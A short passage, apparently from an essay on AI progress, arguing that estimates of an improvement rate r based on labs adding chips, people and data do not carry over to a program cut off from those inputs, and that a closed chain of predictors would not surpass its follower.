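Such estimates are based on years in which laboratories kept adding chips, people and data. They may help predict what those laboratories will do next, but they do not show what *r* would be for a program cut off from all three. Even with a high *r*, a closed chain of predictors would not surpass its follower, because the chain would only produce the same successors sooner.
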